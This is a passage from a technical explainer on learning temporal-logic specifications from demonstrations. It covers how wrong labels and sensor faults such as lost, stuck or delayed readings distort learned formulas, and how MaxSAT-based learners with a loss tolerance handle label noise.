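The formula contains |P| × |N| descriptions, each at most about as long as a trace, so its size grows in proportion to the trace length and to the square of the number of demonstrations. With 50 positive and 50 negative traces of 20 steps, there are 2,500 descriptions and up to roughly 50,000 nodes. Because this formula exists, the search by increasing n is guaranteed to end. But finding a formula that fits the recordings is no evidence that they are correct, since the construction works just as well on faulty ones.

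The exception is a trace that appears with both labels. The constraints then require y(n, 0) to be both true and false on the same trace, which is impossible for any n. A learner that neither checks for this beforehand nor limits n will search forever.

### What one lost reading does

Suppose the cooling in a server room must never stop, so the true formula is G AC. The sample contains five demonstrations, all recorded correctly:

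| Demonstration | Label | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | positive | {AC} | {AC} | {AC} |
| P2 | positive | {hot,AC} | {AC} | {AC} |
| N1 | negative | {AC} | {} | {AC} |
| N2 | negative | {AC} | {AC} | {} |
| N3 | negative | {} | {AC} | {AC} |

An exact learner returns G AC, of size two. No other formula of that size or smaller fits.

Suppose the logger loses the cooling reading at step 1 of P2. The recorded trace becomes {hot,AC}{}{AC}. Its positive label is still right, because the cooling did run throughout. But G AC is false on the recorded trace, so the learner has to reject the true formula.

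The corrupted P2 differs from N1 only in that the room is hot at step 0, so any formula that separates them must mention hot. The smallest formula that fits all five demonstrations is hot ∨ G AC, which has size four. Under this formula, the cooling must always be on unless the room is hot at the start. A model checker using it would accept a controller that never turns on the cooling when the server room starts out hot.

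The result gives no sign that anything went wrong. The formula agrees with all five labels, and the only other formula of its size that does is the same one with the two sides of the "or" swapped. It is longer than G AC, but an engineer without the correct recordings has nothing to compare it with, and many real requirements have exceptions.

More negative demonstrations could rule out hot ∨ G AC. For example, {hot,AC}{AC}{} satisfies this formula, so adding that trace as a negative demonstration would force the learner to return a different one. The learner still couldn't return G AC, because any formula it returns must accept the corrupted trace. An error would become apparent only if the sample also contained {hot,AC}{}{AC} as a negative demonstration.

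The learner prefers short formulas, but only among those that fit every demonstration. It cannot choose a much shorter formula that misses one, so a stray reading can force it to add an exception that makes the formula longer. Raha and colleagues warn that exact learning from samples with wrong labels often overfits. As in the server room, a wrong reading under a correct label can have the same effect.

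Neider and Gavran tested their learner on samples with what they call noise, by which they mean an extra proposition unrelated to the formula. Every reading in those samples was correct. In the server room, hot is such a proposition. The learner ignores it in the correct sample but uses it as the exception after the lost reading.

Collecting more data can make the learned formula worse, because a larger sample usually contains more errors. If one reading in a thousand is wrong, a sample of 200 demonstrations, each with 20 steps and three propositions, has about 12 errors in its 12,000 readings. Not every error changes the learned formula, but an exact learner must find a formula consistent with all of them.

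Errors may also slow the search. In the BOLT comparison, each of the 500 tasks in one family has a single positive trace and many negative traces that differ from it by only a few bits. Scarlet solved 3 of these tasks within a minute, and BOLT solved 304. A wrong reading can create the same kind of near-identical pair, as it did with P2 and N1. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) also report in *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* that the exact learner timed out on some samples with 5% of the labels flipped.

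### Learning from positive demonstrations alone

Robot demonstrations often show only successful runs. Without negative traces, the basic learning task has a trivial solution, because the smallest formula that fits is "true", which every trace satisfies.

Roy and colleagues therefore look for the tightest formula of size at most n. It must hold on every positive trace, and there must be no strictly stronger formula within the size limit that also holds on all of them. Without the limit, the tightest formula would accept only the recorded traces. Several formulas can qualify, since two formulas may each allow a trace that the other forbids, and the algorithm returns one of them.

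The search starts with "true" as the current formula and repeats these steps:

1. A SAT solver looks for a candidate of size at most n that accepts all the positive traces, rejects all the artificial negative traces collected so far, and rejects at least one trace that the current formula accepts.
2. If the candidate implies the current formula, it is tighter and replaces it.
3. Otherwise, the candidate accepts some trace that the current formula rejects. The algorithm adds this trace to the artificial negatives, which rules the candidate out. (The published pseudocode swaps the two formulas in this step, which would not rule it out.)

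When the solver finds no more candidates, the method returns the current formula. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, this method was on average three times as fast as one that used only artificial negatives.

The method is not guaranteed to find the true formula, even when the recordings are perfect. Roy and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold, which implies that no learner can always identify an LTLf formula exactly from positive examples. Other methods add information beyond the examples. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, for example, assume that the demonstrator was also trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length.

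When every demonstration is taken as correct, a corrupted trace forces the formula to allow too much. Suppose the learner sees only P1 and P2 from the server room, with a size limit of two. If both recordings are correct, the formulas that fit include AC, F AC, X AC and G AC. On traces of at least two steps, G AC is the tightest of these. With the lost reading in P2, G AC and X AC no longer fit. The tightest remaining formula is AC, which requires cooling at the first step but lets the controller switch it off for good afterwards.

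Raising the size limit lets the learner return a more detailed formula, but that formula still has to accept the corrupted demonstration {hot,AC}{}{AC}, in which the cooling stops. Adding correct demonstrations does not remove this requirement. A thousand more traces with uninterrupted cooling would all satisfy G AC, but the learner would still have to reject that formula because the corrupted trace violates it.

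The same could happen with real data. Gaglione and colleagues learned formulas from 10,000 positive drone traces, divided into three groups. One formula was (F x₃) → (G x₃), where x₃ means that the drone is gliding. Under this formula, the drone either glides for the whole flight or never glides. If the recorder had missed one step of an otherwise continuous glide, F x₃ would be true and G x₃ false on that trace, and the learner could not have returned this formula for any group containing that trace.

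## Tolerating wrong labels

A correctly recorded demonstration can still have the wrong label. Gaglione and colleagues attribute such errors to measurement noise and to uncertainty in classifying demonstrations as wanted or unwanted. An exact learner has to fit the wrong labels too, which often makes its formula longer.

The alternative is to accept a formula that misclassifies a few examples, since their labels may be wrong. An earlier Bayesian method allowed this, but only for formulas that fit a given template. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) presented a learner that tolerates wrong labels and needs no template.

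### Loss and tolerance

The loss of a formula is the share of demonstrations that it misclassifies:

loss(φ) = (number of traces in P that violate φ + number of traces in N that satisfy φ) / (|P| + |N|)

The engineer sets a tolerance κ between 0 and 1, and the learner searches for the smallest formula with a loss of at most κ. Setting κ to 0 gives exact learning.

In this invented example, the server room supplies 20 correctly recorded demonstrations of three steps each, and the true formula is again G AC. In eight demonstrations the cooling never stops, and these eight cover every combination of hot and cool steps. The other twelve each contain a one-step outage, with four outages at each of steps 0, 1 and 2. The four demonstrations with an outage at the same step differ in when the room is hot. Someone then wrongly labels one of the demonstrations with an outage at step 1 as positive.

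An exact learner must accept the mislabeled trace and reject the three other traces with an outage at step 1. Those traces differ from it only in when the room is hot, so the learned formula must mention heat, which is irrelevant to the requirement. With κ = 0.05, the learner may misclassify one demonstration in 20. G AC then qualifies because it agrees with the other 19 demonstrations, and no other formula of size one or two does. Fitting all 20 would take a larger formula, so the learner returns G AC, the true formula, despite the wrong label.

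### Hard and soft constraints

A SAT solver must satisfy every constraint, so it can't return a solution that fits only most of the labels. Gaglione and colleagues replaced it with a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver, which accepts both hard and soft constraints. The solver must satisfy every hard constraint. Each soft constraint has a weight, and the solver maximises the total weight of those it satisfies.

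The constraints themselves are almost the same as in the exact learner:

| Constraint | Kind |
|---|---|
| The nodes form a valid formula | hard |
| The truth values y(i, t) follow from the formula and the trace | hard |
| y(n, 0) is true for a positive trace | soft |
| y(n, 0) is false for a negative trace | soft |

The constraints on truth values have to stay hard. If the solver could break them, it could set y(n, 0) to match every label, whatever the formula meant.

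The weights of all the traces add up to 1, so the satisfied weight equals 1 minus the loss, and maximising it gives a formula with the lowest loss among all formulas of size n. If every trace in the server room example has the same weight, each of the 20 soft constraints weighs 0.05, and each misclassified demonstration lowers the satisfied weight by 0.05.

The learner starts with n = 1 and increases n until the satisfied weight reaches 1 − κ, which is 0.95 here. No formula of size one reaches 0.95. AC, for example, checks only step 0, so it accepts the four outages at step 2 and the three at step 1 that still carry a negative label. It therefore misclassifies seven of the 20 demonstrations and reaches only 0.65. At n = 2, G AC reaches exactly 0.95 and the search ends. The result is minimal because the solver has already found the best formula of every smaller size, and each had a loss above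 κ. The search always ends because the long formula that lists the differences between recordings has a loss of zero.

A trace that appears with both labels makes a loss of zero impossible, but it causes only one misclassification, so the search can still succeed if κ is large enough.

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022) extend the 2021 work in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data*. They explain that the learned formula can't be larger than the true one if the true formula has a loss of at most κ on the mislabelled sample, because the true formula is then one of the candidates. Exact learning doesn't guarantee this when some labels are wrong.

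The guarantee covers only the formula's size, so the learned formula may be smaller than the true one and mean something else. In the server room, AC has a loss of 0.35, so once κ reaches that value, AC qualifies and the search stops at size one.

### Decision trees over formulas

MaxSAT learning is slow for large formulas because the solver has to find the whole formula at once. Gaglione and colleagues therefore added a second algorithm, which builds a decision tree out of small formulas. Each inner node contains a formula. Traces that satisfy it go down one branch, and the rest go down the other. Each leaf is "true" or "false". The tree is equivalent to a single formula, such as (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ ¬φ₁.

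The algorithm works from the root down:

1. If negative traces make up at most κ of the sample, it returns the leaf "true". If positive traces do, it returns "false".
2. Otherwise, it uses MaxSAT to find the smallest formula whose score is at least µ, a minimum that the user sets.
3. It splits the sample into traces that satisfy this formula and traces that violate it, and repeats the procedure on each part.

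The obvious score, the share of traces that a formula classifies correctly, fails on samples where one class far outnumbers the other. Gaglione and colleagues give the example of one positive trace and 99 negative ones. The formula "false" classifies 99% of them correctly, so it passes a minimum score of 0.9. But every trace violates "false", so splitting the sample with it leaves one part empty and the other unchanged, and the algorithm can repeat this step forever.

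They solved this with class weights. The positive traces have a total weight of 0.5, and so do the negative traces, however many there are of each. "False" then scores only 0.5, and any formula that scores higher must put at least one trace in each part.

The finished tree has a loss of at most κ, but it may be far from minimal. A low µ makes the search faster because the solver can stop at a small, crude formula for each node, but the tree then needs more nodes.

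### The benchmark with flipped labels

In 2021, Gaglione and colleagues compared their learners with those of Neider and Gavran. They generated 148 samples from 12 known formulas, such as G(p₁ → G p₀). Each sample had 12 to 1,000 traces of up to 15 steps. They made a second, noisy set by randomly flipping up to 5% of the labels in each sample. They limited each run to 900 seconds.

| Learner | Timeouts, clean | Timeouts, noisy | Average size, clean | Average size, noisy |
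|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact learner | 36 | 124 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.001 | 47 | 130 | 3.47 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.05 | 27 | 87 | 2.86 | 2.95 |
| MaxSAT, κ = 0.1 | 26 | 40 | 2.59 | 2.54 |
| MaxSAT tree, κ = 0.05, µ = 0.8 | 23 | 85 | 6.77 | 7.05 |
| MaxSAT tree, κ = 0.05, µ = 0.6 | 7 | 38 | 30.91 | 56.55 |

The flipped labels raised the exact learner's timeouts from 36 to 124, but the MaxSAT learner's timeouts rose only from 26 to 40 with κ = 0.1. Tolerating misclassified traces accounts for this difference, since MaxSAT problems are themselves harder to solve than SAT problems. With κ = 0.001, the MaxSAT learner could misclassify one trace in a sample of 1,000 and none in any smaller sample, and it timed out more often than the exact learner.

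A tolerance of κ = 0.05 covered every flipped label, so the true formula always qualified, yet 87 runs timed out. More than half of the improvement over the exact learner came from raising κ to 0.1, twice the highest share of wrong labels. The tree with µ = 0.6 had about as few timeouts at κ = 0.05, but with an average size of 56.55, most of its formulas would be very hard to read.

The average sizes cover only finished runs. On the noisy samples, the exact learner's average of 5.96 comes from 24 runs and MaxSAT's average of 2.54 at κ = 0.1 comes from 108, so the two averages cover different sets of samples.

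The experiment measured time and size, but not how often a learner recovered the true formula. The sizes suggest that the learners usually did not recover it. Nine of the 12 true formulas have a size of at least five as written, and the largest has a size of 19. On a clean sample, a MaxSAT formula smaller than the exact learner's must misclassify a correctly labelled trace, because the exact learner would otherwise have found it first. Such a formula can't be equivalent to the true one. The drop in average size from 3.76 to 2.59 suggests that this happened often.

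Roy and Huang define a learned formula's error as the probability that it disagrees with the true formula on a randomly drawn trace. A formula can have a low loss on the sample but a high error, or the reverse if many labels are wrong.

Random flips are the easiest label errors to tolerate. If a person misunderstands a rule and mislabels every demonstration of it, the wrong labels are consistent with one another, so the smallest formula that fits them may express the misunderstanding exactly.

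### Later learners

Some methods address wrong labels without MaxSAT. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) describes a neural network that learns LTLf formulas and, separately, a MaxSAT variant of an existing SAT learner. In its noisy test, 1% of the labels on 1,000 traces were inverted. Raha and colleagues use the same loss with a threshold and adapt Scarlet to it, which makes learning faster but no longer guarantees a minimal formula.

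In their 2025 survey, Neider and Roy compare 12 lines of work on learning LTL. Five accept noisy labels, and of those only the MaxSAT method guarantees a minimal formula. The two that use graph neural networks offer no guarantees. Neider and Roy expect that almost any learner based on constraint solving could tolerate wrong labels in a similar way if its solver allows soft constraints.

Some of the newest learners, such as Bathie and colleagues' BOLT tool and Roy and Huang's query-based learner, still have to fit every label.

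### How to choose κ

Gaglione and colleagues describe κ as the percentage of noise to tolerate, which suggests setting it to the share of labels believed to be wrong. A second person could relabel a random subset to estimate that share. But the learner can also misclassify correctly labeled demonstrations, because it returns the smallest formula within the limit. If κ = 0.1 and every label is correct, it can still misclassify a tenth of the demonstrations to make the formula one node smaller.

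In practice κ also controls running time. The 2022 work extends the method to signal temporal logic and applies it to recordings of a robot that pushes a ball. The learner had to tell each of the robot's four strategies from the other three, using 150 positive and 150 negative traces. For one strategy, it found a formula of size two with a loss of 19.33% in 37 seconds, but took 38 minutes to find one of size three with a loss of 15.67%. Lowering κ slightly can multiply the running time by about sixty, which tempts users to set κ higher than the labels justify. Fahim and colleagues used κ = 0.25 in their heating and cooling experiments and values from 0.14 to 0.25 for other formulas.

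Testing the formula on demonstrations not used for learning can reveal a poor choice. Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data* with 288 recorded breaths from a single patient on a ventilator. In half of them, the patient tried to breathe in but the effort was too weak to trigger the machine. Their learned STL formulas misclassified 17% of the held-out breaths on average, with 20% false positives and 14% false negatives. Reporting the two rates separately matters for safety because the loss counts a false alarm and a missed hazard equally, although their consequences are very different. Held-out labels can be wrong too, so a low loss on them does not prove the formula correct.

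### When the minority shows a hazard

Suppose a sample has 20 demonstrations, 16 positive and four negative because they show a hazard. The formula "true" accepts every trace, so it misclassifies only the four negative ones. Its loss is 4/20 = 0.2, so it passes when κ = 0.25.

The encoding has no symbol for "true", but hot → hot means the same and has size two. The search therefore stops at size two or earlier and returns whichever formula of that size has the lowest loss. If the correct formula is G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), which has size seven, the learner cannot reach it. If the learner returns "true", every system passes verification and every controller meets the specification. Samples like this are likely in safety work, where negative demonstrations are expensive or dangerous to collect.

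With class weights, each positive demonstration weighs 0.5/16, or about 0.03, and each hazard weighs 0.5/4 = 0.125. This raises the weighted loss of "true" from 0.2 to 0.5, so it no longer passes. But with κ = 0.25, a formula that misclassifies two of the four hazards still passes. The decision-tree algorithm stops before using its class weights, because its stopping rule uses the unweighted share of negative traces. Only 20% are negative, so the algorithm returns the single leaf "true".

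Balancing the classes also doesn't help with a rare hazard within a class. Suppose a delivery robot has ten positive and ten negative demonstrations. In eight of the negative ones it hits a wall, and in the other two it enters a stairwell. The true formula is G ¬(wall ∨ stairs), which has size five. The formula G ¬wall has size three and misclassifies only the two stairwell traces. Its loss is 0.1 with or without class weights, because the classes are the same size. With κ = 0.1, the learner will never return the larger formula, and a model checker using G ¬wall would accept a robot that enters the stairwell on every run.

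The learner cannot distinguish two rare hazards from two labeling mistakes using the labels alone. In both cases, a few demonstrations disagree with a short formula that fits the rest. Ignoring their labels is right for the misfiled server room outage but dangerous for the stairwell hazard.

The MaxSAT method allows a different weight for every trace, so an engineer could protect particular demonstrations. The learner has to match the label of any trace that weighs more than κ, because misclassifying that trace alone would exceed the tolerance. If the two stairwell traces weigh 0.15 each and κ is 0.1, the learner has to reject both, but it can still overrule up to two of the other 18 labels. Someone has to know in advance which demonstrations show a rare hazard and check by hand that their labels and recordings are right, because the learner has to fit protected demonstrations exactly.

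## Why sensor faults and data loss are not label errors

A learner with a tolerance κ can return a formula that disagrees with a few labels, but it still treats every reading in every trace as correct. Fahim and colleagues point out that sensor faults, measurement errors and data loss break this assumption. They cause trace errors, which are wrong or missing readings in a trace, whatever its label.

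### What goes wrong inside a recording

*Tureis* (2026), which studies faulty smart-home devices, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but returning wrong data. The most common faults of the second kind are outliers, spikes, stuck values, high noise and drift. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) also tests missing data and signals stretched or compressed in time.

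For learning formulas, it matters whether the engineer knows where an error is and whether the same error recurs in other traces:

| Error | Does the engineer know where it is? | Does it recur across traces? |
|---|---|---|
| Random flip of one reading | no | no, flips are scattered |
| Stuck sensor | rarely | yes, until someone repairs the sensor |
| Threshold error, from drift or a badly chosen threshold | no | yes, wherever readings come close to the threshold |
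| Reading marked as missing | yes | sometimes, for example when a sensor has shut down |
| Dropped time step | only if the logger numbers or timestamps the steps | sometimes, for example on an overloaded network |
| Delayed reading | only if the sensor timestamps its own readings | yes, if the delay is constant |

A stuck sensor is hard to notice because, as *Tureis* explains, the stuck value can lie inside the normal operating range. A small error that moves a reading across a threshold can be just as hard to notice. In the first cooling-system example, the room measured 26.3, 24.6 and 23.9 °C, and the threshold was 25 °C. If the thermometer drifts upwards by half a degree, the middle reading becomes 25.1 °C and the trace becomes {hot,Occ}{hot,Occ,AC}{}. The room now seems hot and occupied at step 1 with no cooling at step 2, so a correct run appears to violate the requirement.

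Errors also tend to cluster. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of these. The accompanying software injects such faults into recordings in unbroken runs of faulty frames. The paper also reports that public driving datasets concentrate on bad weather and contain few internal faults, so they are a poor guide to how often sensors fail in service.

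Firmer numbers are available for business process records, though these are a different kind of data. *eST² Miner* (2025) cites two public event logs in which 87% and 5% of events have the same timestamp as the event before them. In the first log, timestamps therefore rarely show which event came next, and formulas containing the operator X ("next") depend on that order. The 87% is not an error rate, though, because some of those activities may have had no fixed order in reality.

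### Correct demonstrations that cost too much

A demonstration can be imperfect without containing an error. In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson learn from a demonstrator who always satisfies the formula but may do so inefficiently. In one task, a robot arm must deliver soup in an open-top box without spilling it. If the arm takes a long detour but delivers the soup without a spill, the demonstration is correct, though inefficient.

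Their method allows for this by penalising departures from the optimal path instead of forbidding them. But it still treats the recorded positions as exact and requires them to satisfy the learned formula. If a faulty sensor showed the box tipping over during a successful delivery, the formula would have to permit tipping.

### Four errors in a three-step trace

The requirement in the running example is G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), and the trace {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} satisfies it. The next table shows three errors in that positive demonstration and one in the negative demonstration {hot,Occ}{Occ}{}. The last column shows whether the true formula disagrees with the label after the error, which is all that the loss measures.

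| Error | Recorded trace | Label | Does the true formula hold? | Adds to the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occ lost at step 0 | {hot}{Occ,AC}{} | positive | yes | no |
| AC lost at step 1 | {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} | positive | no | yes |
| Step 1 dropped | {hot,Occ}{} | positive | no | yes |
| False AC at step 1 | {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} | negative | yes | yes |

If the Occ reading is lost at step 0, the recorded room is never hot and occupied at once, so the requirement holds trivially and the loss stays at zero. But the recording no longer gives any evidence that cooling should follow heat and occupancy. Before the fault, the smallest formulas that fit the positive and negative demonstrations were X AC and F AC. With the negative demonstration unchanged, ¬Occ, a wrong explanation of the same size, now fits too because only the positive recording seems to start with an empty room. No controller can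 guarantee ¬Occ, since occupancy is an input.

When AC is lost at step 1, the recording is identical to that of a real hazard but has a positive label, so it looks exactly like a label error. A learner with a large enough κ can override that label and still return the true formula.

When step 1 is dropped from the recording, X AC at step 0 refers to the original step 2, when the cooling was off. The recording counts as one misclassification, but correcting a single reading can't restore the original trace, because the recording is missing a step. Adding AC to the last set gives {hot,Occ}{AC}, which satisfies the requirement but isn't what happened.

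A dropped step can also hide a fault. A controller that reacts one step late produces {hot,Occ}{Occ}{Occ,AC}, which violates the requirement. Without the middle step, the recording is {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}, and the late controller appears to be on time.

A false AC reading at step 1 makes the recorded hazard identical to the safe run. If the sample contains both, a large enough κ lets the learner tolerate the contradiction but doesn't restore the record of the hazard. If this was the only recording of a hot, occupied room left uncooled, the sample no longer contains an example of what the requirement forbids.

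### Steps that disappear, repeat or swap places

Runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor checks a running system against a formula, faces a similar problem because the connection is often unreliable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order. It also mentions lost telemetry from unmanned aircraft, which can cause spurious readings and force engineers to adjust their monitors by hand.

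A trace can change in four basic ways. Loss removes one step, corruption replaces one step with any other, stutter repeats a step, and an out-of-order change swaps two neighbouring steps. The effect on the cooling requirement depends on where the change falls. If step 1 of {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} is repeated, the trace still satisfies the requirement, but repeating step 0 gives {hot,Occ}{hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{}, where the cooling seems to come a step late. Swapping either pair of neighbouring steps also makes this correct run look like a violation.

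Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite errors in the recording. Suppose a logger loses whole steps but makes no other errors. If its recording satisfies F AC (the cooling eventually comes on), that verdict is trustworthy, because losing steps can't add an AC event. If the recording violates F AC, the verdict is not trustworthy, because the cooling may have come on during a lost step. For G ¬hot (it is never hot), only a violation is trustworthy, because a lost step may have been hot.

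Neither verdict is trustworthy for the cooling requirement, because the dropped step made a correct run look like a violation and a late controller look correct. Kauffman and colleagues proved that a verdict is trustworthy for one change exactly when it is trustworthy for any number of changes, so both verdicts remain untrustworthy even if we assume that each trace lost at most one step.

### How small error rates add up

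Suppose, for illustration, that each reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A trace with three propositions and 15 steps contains 45 readings, so about 36% of such traces (1 − 0.99⁴⁵) would contain at least one error.

Many of these errors don't affect a given formula. For example, G ¬p depends only on the 15 readings of p. A trace that satisfies G ¬p appears to violate it if any of those readings is wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. A trace in which p occurs once appears to satisfy the formula only if the logger misses that occurrence and gets the other 14 readings right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.9%.

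The table extends the calculation to longer traces. The last column gives the expected loss of the true formula G ¬p when half the demonstrations satisfy it and the other half violate it exactly once.

| Steps | Traces with any wrong reading | Obedient traces that appear to break G ¬p | Violations that appear to obey it | Expected loss of G ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36% | 14% | 0.9% | 7% |
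| 50 | 78% | 39% | 0.6% | 20% |
| 100 | 95% | 63% | 0.4% | 32% |

With κ = 0.05, a large sample of 15-step traces would usually rule out the true formula, even though every label is right and 99% of the readings are correct. Longer traces make this worse. At 100 steps, κ would have to be about 0.32 to keep the true formula, and the learner could then contradict almost a third of the labels. The right κ depends on trace length and on the unknown formula, so an engineer can't find it by checking labels.

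Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic here. At the same overall rate, bursts of errors affect fewer traces than independent errors do, but they damage each affected trace more.

### Why "always" and "eventually" fail differently

For F p ("eventually p"), the same percentages apply with the labels reversed. Among 15-step traces, about 14% of those where p never happens appear to contain it, while 0.9% of those where p happens once appear to lack it. Reading errors therefore mostly damage positive demonstrations of "always" rules and negative demonstrations of "eventually" rules.

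When a positive trace appears to break G ¬p, a learner that fits it has to add an exception, as with hot ∨ G AC in the server room, and the formula becomes too weak. When a negative trace appears to satisfy F p, the learner has to require something more than p, and the formula may become too strong. Learners that use only positive demonstrations are therefore highly vulnerable to these faults when the true rule is an "always" rule, but much less so when it is an "eventually" rule.

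Whether a logger loses readings or invents them also matters. A logger that only loses readings can't make a trace that satisfies G ¬p appear to violate it. But for G AC, which requires that the cooling never stop, every lost reading of AC looks like an outage. At a loss rate of 1%, the same logger would make 14% of the positive demonstrations of G AC appear to violate it.

### Faults that repeat in every recording

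Tolerating wrong labels only helps if most demonstrations are sound. Suppose the sensor on the cooling unit is stuck at "off" while 20 demonstrations are collected. The room becomes hot and occupied in all of them, and the cooling responds correctly in the ten positive ones but fails to respond in the ten negative ones. All 20 recordings show a room left uncooled, so the true formula rejects them all and has a loss of 0.5. The formula AC, which has size one, also rejects them all and has the same loss. The learner therefore can't return the true formula, because the formula's loss is too high if κ is below 0.5, and the learner stops at size one if κ is 0.5 or more.

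The same problem arises in any sample where AC is missing from every step. X AC is then always false, so (hot ∧ Occ) → X AC is true exactly when ¬(hot ∧ Occ) is. G ¬(hot ∧ Occ) therefore has the same loss as the true formula, and its size is five instead of seven. A learner that returns the smallest formula within the tolerance κ will never return the true one, whatever κ is and however many such recordings the engineer adds. The shorter formula requires that the room never be hot and occupied at once, which no controller can guarantee. If only one logger in ten has the fault, most recordings are sound, and the tolerance may be enough to absorb the faulty ones.

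A constant delay can be harder to detect because it may cause no misclassification. Suppose the cooling sensor always reports one step late, so that {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} is recorded as {hot,Occ}{Occ}{AC}. The formula G((hot ∧ Occ) → X X AC) then fits every label, provided that no positive recording has the room hot and occupied in its last two steps. A controller built from this formula may turn the cooling on one step too late. Possenti and colleagues list mismatched timing between sensors among the faults of autonomous vehicles, so the problem can also occur in systems faster than air conditioning.

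### Treating trace errors as label errors

One could object that trace errors do not require a separate method. When the true formula disagrees with the label of a corrupted recording, one can treat the recording as correct and the label as wrong. A sample with trace errors then becomes a sample with label errors, which existing learners can process without modification.

Tolerating a loss of up to κ works when the errors are few and scattered. The true formula must have a loss of at most κ on the recordings, and every smaller formula must exceed that bound. With the lost AC reading, for example, overruling one label can be enough to recover the true formula.

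But the translation leaves out the lost Occ reading, because the formula and the label still agree. It also leaves out how accurate a recording is. A 15-step trace with one wrong reading still has 44 correct ones, yet a learner that overrules the trace's label treats the whole trace as an example of the opposite behaviour.

The resulting label errors are also uneven. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes random classification noise, which flips every label with the same probability, from Massart noise, where the probability varies from example to example. In the calculation for G ¬p, reading errors produced disagreements on 14% of traces that satisfied the formula but only 0.9% of those that violated it. Massart noise allows such differences as long as each probability stays below one half, but a stuck sensor can push a probability past that limit.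 If the cooling sensor always reads "off" and safe runs outnumber hazards, most recordings of {hot,Occ}{Occ}{} have a positive label, and collecting more data adds evidence for accepting a hazard.

Learning theory treats errors in an example's description and errors in its label as separate problems. *List Learning with Attribute Noise* (2020) studies the first kind, called attribute noise. Its results carry over to traces of a fixed length, where each reading is one attribute and G ¬p over 15 steps is a conjunction of 15 negated attributes. According to the paper, label noise does not capture attribute noise, which is much harder to handle. The learned rule must be accurate on the true examples, which the learner never sees. Sloan, and Goldman and Sloan, earlier proved that, in general, no amount of such noisy data is enough to determine which rules are accurate.

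Learning is easier when the error rate is known. If each attribute flips independently with a known probability, a method by Shackelford and Volper can efficiently learn rules that join conditions with "and". Measuring how often a logger fails is therefore useful, but a learner that treats these failures only as wrong labels can't use the measurement.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a limit for the worst case, in which an adversary may alter both examples and labels. No learner can guarantee an error rate below ε once the share of altered examples exceeds 2ε/(1 + 2ε). For an error rate of 5%, the limit is about 9% of examples, far below the 36% of traces that contain a wrong reading in the calculation above. No adversary chooses the sensor faults, so learning from such traces may still succeed, but a guarantee must rest on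 some assumption about how the errors arise.

### Gaps in known places

Process mining, which reconstructs workflows from event logs, has studied incomplete recordings for years. *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques* (2025) sorts recording errors into missing, incorrect, imprecise and irrelevant data. Missing data can be visible in the log, as when a field is blank, or invisible, as when a whole event is absent. *Graph-based Event Log Repair* (2025) gives an example of a loan application with two activity names and one timestamp blank and one event absent.

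The simplest remedy is to delete damaged traces. *Cross-Organizational Analysis of Parliamentary Processes* (2025) removed every trace with a missing timestamp. *A Deep Learning Approach for Repairing Missing Activity Labels in Event Logs* (Lu, Chen and Poon, 2022) shows how deletion can distort the result, using an example of three airport passengers. One goes through normal check-in and security but then uses priority boarding, and the log is missing the names of that passenger's check-in and boarding events. Deleting the two events gives a reconstructed process in which passengers can reach security without checking in. Deleting the whole trace gives one in which nobody can use priority boarding after normal security. In learning from demonstrations, deletion is especially harmful when the damaged trace is one of the few that record a hazard.

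Another remedy is to fill in the missing activity. Lu and colleagues train a neural network to predict it from the events before and after it, together with details such as who carried it out. In the airport example, this information isn't enough to identify the missing activity, because the same employee handles normal and priority boarding, and the only complete trace with normal security continues to normal boarding. A repair based on what usually happens would therefore erase the unusual route, and could erase a rare hazard in the same way.

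Some errors can be detected because they make the recorded events impossible. Ardimento et al. (2026), in *Improving Hospital Process Management through Process Mining*, found hospital records in which discharge came before admission. They corrected the time using the patient's nearest reliable timestamp when this gave a plausible order, and otherwise left the record unchanged. This approach requires already knowing a rule that the data must obey, and few such rules may be available when the aim is to learn them.

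A gap that the logger has marked leaves far fewer possible traces than an error in an unknown place. Suppose the logger marks the AC reading at step 1 of {hot,Occ}{Occ,AC}{} as missing. Two traces are then possible, one with the cooling on at that step and one with it off. Without the mark, and assuming at most one wrong reading, any of the nine readings could be wrong, which leaves ten possible traces including the recording itself. Someone who knew the requirement could use the positive label to recover the missing reading, since only one of the two traces satisfies the requirement. A learner has not yet inferred the requirement, so it can't use the label to repair the trace before learning starts.

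## Learning from the traces that might have happened

For each demonstration, Fahim and colleagues' method lists every trace that might have produced the recording, then looks for a small formula that fits at least one trace on each list. This means the recordings don't need to be repaired before learning starts.

### Hamming distance and trace estimates

The list depends on how far a recording may be from the truth. Fahim and colleagues measure this with the Hamming distance, which counts the differences between two sequences of equal length. For two traces u and v, it is the number of single readings on which they differ:

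d(u, v) = Σ over all steps i of |u[i] △ v[i]|

Here u[i] △ v[i] contains the propositions that belong to exactly one of the two sets at step i. The distance between {a}{b} and {}{b} is 1. Replacing {a} with {b} at one step gives a distance of 2, because the readings of a and b both change.

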